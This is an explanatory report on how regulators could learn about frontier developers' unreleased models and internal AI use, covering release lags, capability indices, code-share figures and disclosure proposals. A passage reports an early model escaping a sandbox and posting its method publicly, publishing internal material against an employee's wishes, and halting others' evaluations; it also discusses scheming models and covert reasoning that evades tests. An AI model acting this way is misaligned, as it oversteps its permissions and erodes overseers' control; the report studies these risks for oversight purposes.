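# How regulators could learn of unreleased AI capabilities and of AI use inside developers

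## Unreleased models and why regulators want to know about them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have each new model working well before their customers can use it. For weeks or months, a developer's staff test and use the model, while outsiders, including officials, mostly know only what the company chooses to tell them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report more. Regulators want to know what the newest models can do and what developers are using them for, in particular how much of the work of building the next model developers have handed to the current one.

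An *internal model* is a trained model, or a version saved during training, that the public cannot use. *Internal use* means that a developer's staff, or AI agents working on their behalf, use a model for the company's own work. Much of the literature calls this "internal deployment". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts running a public model in-house as internal use if it has fewer safety filters or wider access than customers get. *AI research automation* is the use of AI to build better AI, such as by writing training code, preparing data or running experiments. Developers pursue it openly. For example, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

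### From training to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. Engineers save snapshots throughout this process, and each snapshot can be a working model. Some versions are "helpful-only", meaning they have no safeguards and comply with any request, which lets researchers measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Because development produces many versions, a model has no single creation date, which makes it hard to draft a rule that needs one as its starting point.

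Access to a model widens in steps, from the people who train and test it to the wider staff, then to selected outsiders and (usually) to paying customers. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, gives dates for some of these steps.

Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company added a step. For 24 hours, it gave only a small testing group access to the first usable version and kept that version out of the coding agents that staff run on company systems. Safety and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments during that time, including replaying a week of real coding requests from inside the company and trying to get the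 model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and the first early version became available for internal use on February 24.

Anthropic then kept training the model while staff used it day to day, and changed the training several times in response to what staff saw. It shared early versions with some pilot users outside the company and let outside groups, including government organizations, test the model for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. On April 7, 42 days after staff got access, it announced Mythos Preview and opened it to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Delaney and colleagues write "at least six weeks", which is accurate because the testing group had the model before other staff did.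 The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so Anthropic, fearing that wide access would speed up attacks, did not put it on general sale.

An ordinary release takes work that a company can mostly skip if it wants a model only for its own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists some of this work: classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure hosting with cloud partners, legal and communications work, and extra training in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't, such as slide design. Outside assessment often happens before release too. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) had ten business days to run tests before the release of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

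### What outsiders learn from a release

Once a model is on sale, evidence about it accumulates without the developer's help. Kwon and Casper point to users who report what they find, researchers who run experiments, journalists who write about failures, and competitors who look for weaknesses. A regulator can read this evidence and compare it with the company's claims. Internal use produces no such evidence, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how the company uses them.

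That is slightly too strong, since employees talk and companies publish some things voluntarily. But a regulator can't plan around gossip, and voluntary publication has gaps. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its most recent risk report (a developer's written case about the dangers of its models) covered nothing more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Someone relying on that report in March would have thought Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model.

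Internal systems are also harder to track. A commercial product has versions, partly because changing it too often breaks customers' own software. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model, connect it to other models, or give it permission to edit code and launch training runs, without anything resembling a release. AI regulation mostly applies at release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. They describe the problem for AI regulators as circular, because regulators need information to know where to look but have to look to get it.

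### The bodies a developer might tell

Five public bodies come up repeatedly in this debate.

- California's Office of Emergency Services is the state's disaster agency. Under SB 53, a law of September 2025, large developers send it summaries of the risks from their internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- New York's new AI office sits within the state's Department of Financial Services. Its job is to oversee developers under the RAISE Act, whose text is close to California's.
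- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with developers.
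- The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that also tests models with developers' consent.

CAISI and the British institute are testers more than regulators. They matter here because their technical staff can judge what a developer shows them, and a disaster agency may not have such staff.

### Reasons for wanting to know early

METR made the case early, in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, most developers' safety policies centered on testing a model before release. METR objected that this practice comes from products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. Even before release, a sufficiently capable model can endanger people who have never used it.

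The first danger METR lists is theft. If someone steals a model's weights before release, tests scheduled for release day come too late. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use, because a company can end the risks of using a model by stopping, but the weights remain worth stealing. A regulator who knows what models a company has can at least ask whether its security is good enough to protect them. However, Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, so the risk of theft alone isn't a reason to single out unreleased models. METR also concedes that secrecy gives some protection, which means that each additional official who knows about a model slightly increases the risk.

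The essay also warned that, during internal use, employees might misuse a powerful model and AI agents might pursue goals that nobody gave them, sabotage research or copy themselves off the company's machines. These risks were mostly conjecture in January 2025, but early versions of Mythos Preview have since caused milder incidents. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer environment and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, the model published internal technical material on a public code-sharing page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. When another employee asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including those other people were running.

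Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of this kind. It was fairly confident that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks, with no hidden aim, and it judged the risk manageable. That seems a fair reading of the examples, but a regulator should be more interested in when the company found out. The 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behaviors, which emerged only once staff were using the model for real work. An official who had asked Anthropic about the model on February 24 would have received an honest, reassuring answer.

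Safeguards on internal use may also be weaker than those on public use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many instances "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is understandable, because the users are employees and safeguards hinder research, but it makes safety depend more on the good conduct of whoever has access.

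Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published the first long treatment of the argument about power in April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a frontier developer's scarcest labor is its own researchers. If a model could do their work, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Its models would improve faster, the better models would speed up the research again, and a small lead could become one that no rival can close. Selling access to the model would help those rivals, so the company would have reason to keep it in-house. One firm could then gain a great deal of economic and political power without a government noticing, which the group feared could threaten democratic institutions.

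The same paper describes a second route to disaster, in which the models themselves are the cause. A "scheming" model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a company unknowingly used one for AI research, the model would gain computing power, access to the company's code and a role in training its successors.

Both scenarios depend on AI research automation going a long way. Stix and colleagues could offer little direct evidence of this, and they called parts of their account of internal systems speculative. Their examples of long internal use were mixed. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, and it kept its voice-cloning model Voice Engine internal for more than a year, apparently out of caution. Someone who doubts the scenarios still has some reason to want the reporting, because reports on how far automation has gone would be among the best ways to show that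 the fear is overblown.

The last reason is that people need time to prepare. METR gave the example of image generators. If people know that a model can produce a convincing photograph of any scene, they can be more wary of photographs, but if they don't know, whoever has the model can fool them. Mythos Preview is a more serious case, because the people who maintain browsers and operating systems need to fix flaws before others acquire the same skill. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between public and internal models makes it more likely that AI will outrun society's ability to understand and respond to it. It adds that public access spreads power and gives safety researchers better models to study. On this view, telling a regulator is only a partial remedy, because a regulator who knows about a model still can't give anyone else access to it.

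### Whether the lag is long enough to matter

One reasonable objection is that regulators would gain only a few weeks' notice, which may not justify the effort. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates the value of what insiders know. His median guess is that a job at a frontier developer would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. His examples of longer delays are from older models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for ten months. Competition has since increased the pressure to release finished models, and he thinks developers now do so fairly soon after training and testing. Delaney and colleagues also see a shorter wait, citing three weeks of outside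 testing for GPT-5, though they note that internal testing may have run longer. Even Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, had published test results within six weeks.

Insiders don't always understand what they have, either. Buck recalls that ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it. A regulator with full access to OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 might have learned very little about what was coming.

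This is a persuasive account of the recent past, but it applies only partly to regulators. Buck is a researcher who already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, and his 2.5 months measure what he would gain beyond that. An official without such friends starts out knowing less. Buck also ranks early knowledge of capabilities second, behind inside information about how companies train their models to behave, what goes wrong, and whether the people in charge make good decisions under pressure. A release reveals little of that, however soon it comes, so a short lag before release helps regulators learn more about what models can do than about how a company is using them.

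Buck expects the lag to grow again if one company pulls ahead because its AI is speeding up its research, since a company with a secure lead is under less pressure to release. Patel expects the same and adds that when progress speeds up, the same lag in weeks means a larger gap in ability. There are signs that the lag has begun to grow. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were, on average, about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's combined benchmark index between late February and late September 2026. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that people there were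 debating whether to keep future ones in-house permanently.

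## What an undisclosed advance is and how the gap is measured

An *undisclosed advance* is an increase in AI capability that a developer knows about and outsiders do not. The *internal-public gap* is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, measured in time or in test scores. A company can have one without the other. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public about a model it called Model 2, which it planned to keep in-house permanently. Model 2 still added to the gap, but it was no longer undisclosed.

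"Outsiders" is also imprecise. In March 2026, some pilot users and government testers had already tried Claude Mythos Preview, while most officials presumably didn't know it existed. A regulator is concerned with whether its own staff know about a model.

### Four kinds of advance

A new model is the easiest kind to define, because it is a set of weights that someone can list, date and test.

A new training method is harder to assess. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), treats capability as the product of the computing power spent on training and "compute multipliers", algorithmic improvements that get more out of that power. With a new multiplier of two, a company could match its last model using half the computing power, or use the same amount and get a result that used to take double. When researchers first confirm such a method in small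 experiments, no stronger model exists yet, so an official has nothing to test. But the company already has good reason to expect that its next model will be better. A regulator who tracked only computing power would miss this advance.

The third kind is a better way of using an existing model. Engineers can write software that gives a model tools and memory, runs many copies at once and has them check each other's work. They can also spend more computing power on each problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users do.

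Finally, a model may have found something, such as a proof, a recipe for a chemical, or a security flaw like those Mythos Preview found in browsers and operating systems. A finding can be dangerous even if everyone knows about the model that produced it, and testing the model again may not reveal it. Some findings are training methods, which are the main thing developers hope to get from automating AI research.

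### What the developer doesn't know

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out all that a model can do. They may reword the instructions, supply tools, allow more time or train the model further on the task. If they stop too soon, they miss an ability the model has, and even an honest report can't reveal it. The report can still describe how hard they tried, which gives a regulator some idea of how much they might have missed.

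Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. In its August 2026 risk report, it argued that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason or act without leaving visible signs, mostly because they did badly on tests of hidden reasoning. Anthropic added that it might be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that it should worry, since a model with such abilities might also recognize the tests.

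Sometimes a company has the evidence but hasn't looked at it. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. Before that review, Anthropic's managers could honestly have told an official that they knew of no such incident, although an official with access to the test logs might have found one.

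### Slow, selective and concealing developers

Developers can fail to inform a regulator in different ways, which call for different remedies.

A candid but slow developer discloses everything, but does so late. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15. Mowshowitz was impressed by how many unflattering facts Anthropic included without being obliged to, but he thought a month's delay was now quite long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. A regulator can address this kind of delay by setting shorter deadlines.

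A selective developer makes accurate statements but leaves out facts that would change how people read them. The same August report contains a mild example. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had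 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty, which a regulator would have wanted to know about. Officials can reduce this problem by asking specific questions and insisting on the full version.

A concealing developer leaves a model off the list or lies about what it can do. Documented cases among frontier developers are hard to find, but they would also be hard to find if concealment worked. Regulators have difficulty verifying *completeness*, meaning that a declaration leaves nothing out. An official can confirm that every statement in a declaration is accurate and still not know what is missing. Mowshowitz's favorable view of the August report depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which he cannot check. To detect concealment, a regulator needs evidence that doesn't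 pass through the company's management.

These are descriptions of conduct, and one company can fit several of them. The August report was both slow and, in places, selective.

### Hard cases

If a saved version of a half-trained model beats the best public model, it is an undisclosed advance once someone at the company has run the tests that show this. But developers save many versions, and requiring them to report every one would give officials more paperwork than they could handle. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress avoids this problem by dating each internal version from when most employees could use it. That is sensible for studying how a company uses its models, but the chart would leave out a version that only the training team had used, however good it was.

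Now suppose that anyone can buy the developer's best model, but the developer has written private software that makes it much stronger. There is no gap between its internal and public models, but there is still an undisclosed advance if the software relies on a method that outsiders don't know. If the method is widely known and the developer can just spend more on computing power, outsiders can at least work out what is possible, so it seems better to call this a difference in resources. But if the developer uses 10,000 times as much computing power, outsiders may have very little idea what to expect.

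The internal-public gap can also widen without anyone building anything new. Fortune (2026) reported on June 9, 2026, that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. According to Quartz (2026), the model went offline within days. That widened the gap immediately without creating any new capability to disclose.

### Measuring the gap in weeks

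The simplest measure is the number of days between a developer having a model and the public getting it. Both dates are open to interpretation. Selected partners got Mythos Preview 42 days after Anthropic's staff did, but the general public had to wait for Fable 5, which came 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview. Quartz describes Fable 5 as sharing its underlying architecture with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to vetted organizations with fewer restrictions, so different customers had different models on the same day in June.

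Informal estimates put the usual lag at two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a new base model, which comes from a fresh round of pretraining. Updates presumably come out faster because the company has already done much of the work of testing and hosting a similar model. One well-dated example is better evidence than these rules of thumb. The lag for Mythos Preview falls within the range for new base models if measured to the limited release, but not if measured to the release of Fable 5.

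Calendar lag also can't be measured for a model that is never released, so an average over released models leaves out models like Model 2, which a regulator has particular reason to ask about.

### Measuring the gap in index points

The alternative is to compare test scores. Single tests are a poor guide, because strong models soon get nearly everything right and different companies run different tests. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams and goes by the name of item response theory. Each model gets a capability number C, and each test gets a difficulty number D and a steepness number a. The model's expected score on the test is then

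1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If C equals D, the model should score 50%, and its expected score rises toward 100% as C increases above D. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This puts every model and test on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models and tests link them.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's ECI, called AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Relatively few scores connect the internal tests to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores. Outsiders would need Anthropic's private results to recalculate AECI.

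A lead in index points can also understate a model's value to its developer. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, but on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a broad range of general skills because it only needed the model for internal work. The research test has its own oddities, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, but Model 2 still beat Mythos Preview by eight percentage points. A regulator who cared about AI research automation and saw only the index would have thought Model 2 was a minor update.

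People make the opposite error when they translate index points into predictions about real work. Some forecasters use ECI to estimate the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the index-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The index can still be used to judge which of two models is better, but using it to predict what a five-point lead would let a company do is risky.

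Insiders' accounts of their own work can help here, though insiders have products to promote. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the period when OpenAI had its Astra model and the public did not. He called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and said his team had brought some plans forward by six months.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

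Scores for Anthropic's frontier models on its index rose at a nearly constant rate until Mythos Preview, which scored above that trend. On the company's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. A rise of that size would previously have taken around six months.

The size of this acceleration depends on which release is chosen as the breakpoint. Anthropic fitted one slope to the models before the breakpoint and another to those after it. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four. The second estimate rests almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and later models have not kept up that pace.

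It is unclear whether the pace changed or Anthropic simply made one unusually strong model. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about one point above it, within the normal margin of error. Anyone following only the models on general sale that month would have seen progress continuing as usual.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but thinks the internal models rule it out. Adding the internal models to the chart raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and prefers a mixed explanation, in which Mythos brought a substantial jump and progress afterward was about 1.6 times as fast as before. This explanation fits the data well and, given the wide error bars, would be hard to rule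 out. Either way, an outsider with only the public scores would have had much more trouble telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration.

The cause is also in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps the same technique produced its gains later there. In that case, the speedup may not repeat itself, but if the main cause is AI research automation, as METR believes, the speedup could keep growing. The index scores can't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most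 informative.

### Converting weeks into points

Multiplying a lag by the rate of progress converts it into points. The figure of 15.5 points a year comes from Anthropic's fit to its earlier models. METR puts progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and dprkay reads the current trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of 15.3 points a year, close to Anthropic's figure.

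At 15.5 points a year, a two-month lag equals 15.5 × 2/12, or about 2.6 points. At 1.9 times that rate, the lag equals about 4.9 points. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate, so the table includes both ends.

| Pace of progress | Points a year | Worth of a two-month lag | Time to gain five points |
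|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | 15.5 | 2.6 points | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 times | 23.3 | 3.9 points | 2.6 months |
| 1.9 times | 29.5 | 4.9 points | 2.0 months |
| 2.8 times | 43.4 | 7.2 points | 1.4 months |

The table quantifies Patel's point that faster progress widens the gap. Faster progress also makes reporting delays matter more. At the 1.9 rate, the month that Anthropic's August report did not cover amounted to about 2.5 points, more than Model 2's lead over Mythos 5.

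Brinton calculated his average gap of about five points from METR's chart. He compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February, when an early version of Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's staff, to late September, when the chart's last internal model appears. The average was 5.4 when he allowed for the period when Fable 5 was offline, and another variant of the calculation gave 4.5. At the current pace, five points is about two months of progress, close to the 2.5 months of foresight that Buck guessed he would get from an insider's job.

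The gap varies a lot around this average because it widens when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one. The average is also higher because it starts from the moment the biggest jump on the chart reached staff. dprkay notes that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of them, or about three weeks of progress. He takes these to be different versions of the same underlying models.

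Five points could be too low as well. METR's chart leaves out any version that most employees couldn't use, and a model built for research, like Model 2, may be further ahead at research than its score indicates. The figure also covers only one company over seven months.

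## Measuring how developers use their own AI tools

Test scores measure what a model can do, but not how much of a developer's research it is doing. To learn that, a regulator would need figures from inside the company, such as how much computing power goes to staff use of AI, how much of the code AI writes, and what AI agents may do without human approval. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models do not specify which of these figures a developer must supply.

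*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers about the models they use in-house. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of the automation of AI research and of how well people can still oversee the work.

Charnock and colleagues cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. That seems sensible, because an agent that can change training code raises much the same concerns whether or not the public can buy it.

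### What a developer could disclose

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

The capability questions cover how in-house models relate to the public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research ability, and whether they are far ahead in areas such as cyberattacks. The answers would give early warning of risk, and if an in-house model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can guess what safety training it had. The main risk of disclosure is commercial, because a competitor might learn of a new pretraining run long before release, or hear that a rival has moved computing power into internal research and feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators the details first and publishing summaries. The test scores may not stay useful for long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August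 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026, meaning its models scored too close to the top to be told apart.

Usage information covers the tasks that models do, how long they work without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A regulator can use it to judge how much damage a mistake could do. An error in a model that writes training data could carry over into the next model, while an error in one that summarizes meetings probably won't. Developers may worry about revealing how they work, which confidential reporting can mostly address. They may also worry that officials will object to what they learn. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't solve this second problem, but regulators would ask for the information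 precisely to find practices they might object to.

A developer would describe its safety mitigations, covering its monitoring, its rules for human approval and how it has tested both, so that outside experts could look for weaknesses. But a detailed description might help an attacker or a misaligned model get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish general accounts of how they train their models to behave, and share the specifics of their monitoring only with regulators and trusted reviewers.

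The governance questions cover who has access to the models, which uses the company forbids, and how staff report problems. The answers help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how few people control the most capable systems. A company that has to publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them. It might also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. The first problem seems more serious, because a regulator can't request evidence that nobody recorded.

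If developers won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four that place little burden on companies: which worrying behaviors they watch for and how they would respond, how the capabilities of in-house and public models differ, what safeguards exist, and what share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a numerical answer, and none measures how much of the research AI does, so a regulator interested in automation would need to ask further questions.

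Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company's models would gain about seven points on its capability index in 90 days, more than the average gap between its internal and public models. The duty to report significant changes would therefore matter a good deal, but they concede that nobody has yet defined "significant" precisely.

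### Computing power, tokens and staff

When staff hand more work to AI, the company uses more computing power for *inference*, which means running models it has already trained. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how a developer divides its computing power between training, testing, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. They expect companies to have most of this data already, since computing power is expensive and large training runs take months to plan. Sorting the work into categories that mean the same thing at every company is harder.

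A regulator should ask for the amount of computing power a developer uses internally as well as its share of the total, because the share can fall while internal use grows. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of computing power for internal inference and 90 for customers. If internal use triples to 30 units over the next year and customer use quadruples to 360, the internal share falls from 10% to under 8%.

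Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the share of their internal inference that runs on in-house models, measured in computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). The share can differ greatly depending on the unit. If an internal model uses five times as much computing power per token as a public one and staff divide their tokens equally between them, the internal model accounts for 50% of the tokens but 83% of the computing power.

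A regulator could track a developer's internal token use per employee from month to month. A tenfold rise might mean that AI is doing ten times as much work, but it might also mean that a new model reasons at greater length, or that engineers now run several agents on the same problem and keep the best result. The figure also depends on who counts as an employee. If sales staff are included, hiring a large sales team would lower it without any change in the research. A breakdown by team and by model would be more informative.

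Money offers another view. Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research as

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If AI is replacing human work at a developer, computing should take a growing share of its research budget. Companies already track research spending for their accounts and taxes, so this figure is easy to produce. But a bigger training run or a rise in chip prices would also raise that share. The number of researchers is also easy to obtain but hard to interpret. Automation might lead a company to cut jobs, but for a while it can also make the remaining human tasks more valuable, so that the company hires more people.

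### The share of code written by AI

Developers often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues quote a figure of 50% for new code at Google. The two numbers may not be comparable, because each company decides what to count. Anthropic's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that the 80% figure leaves out.

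Anthropic also says that its method of attributing code misses some of Claude's work and that some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. A rough check suggests that together these could account for much of the code not attributed to Claude. The essay puts output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the other 20% would be 8 × 0.2, or 1.6 times what an engineer used to write. Engineers who had delegated most of their coding probably weren't also typing 60% more by hand. If Claude's share was 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the earlier level, which is more believable. A regulator could check any two related figures this way and ask the company to explain the result if it looks odd.

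The share of code written by AI also stops being informative as it nears 100%. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to eight times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. If so, the AI share could at most have doubled while output per person more than tripled.

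### From more code to faster research

Research does not go eight times as fast just because engineers produce eight times as much code, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The project now takes 50 + 50/8 = 56.25 hours, so research speeds up by 100/56.25, or about 1.8 times. If the coding took no time at all, the other 50 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed two. In general, if coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the speedup is

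1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic reports an example in which human review has become a bottleneck because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The calculation assumes that each project needs the same amount of code as before, so code output would also rise by a factor of only 1.8. To produce eight times as much code, Anthropic's staff must be putting far more of it into each piece of research, or writing code for other reasons. Kwa's analysis, which he presents as his own opinion, starts from this observation. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

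Kwa asks how much more valuable a researcher's work becomes if code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same. He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he sets at one half. Multiplying code by eight multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result can exceed two because extra code partly makes up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

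Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and a higher elasticity means easier replacement.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
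| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Across these assumptions, the research speedup hardly changes but the time spent coding changes a lot, so records of how researchers spend their days would show which assumption is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues propose collecting such records with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, though staff might reasonably object to being monitored this way.

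Kwa's estimate depends on how well lines of code measure output. In a METR trial from early 2025, the average developer wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it used to be, its real output is about 4.4 times what it was. Assuming also that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets a research speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be writing things they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a web page for checking on their agents, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa settles on a speedup of about 2.5, but a figure below two is also consistent with the data.

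Even that number covers only researchers' labor, and AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup equals the labor speedup to the power 0.55 multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a labor speedup of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. This figure happens to be close to the 1.8 in the earlier calculation, but the two measure different things. To double the overall pace, researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive.

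Anthropic can report eight times as much code and still estimate its overall speedup at less than twofold, as it did in its August report. Both can be true, but a regulator who received only one figure could be misled. Officials need to specify whether they want the change in code, in researchers' productivity or in the overall pace of progress, and over what period.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and they can cover work that leaves no trace in a code repository. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It based this rating mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the company's models had already saturated most of its tests of autonomous work.

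METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives details of the survey, whose questions Anthropic shared for the review. The most important question asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low even if all 16 respondents had chosen it.

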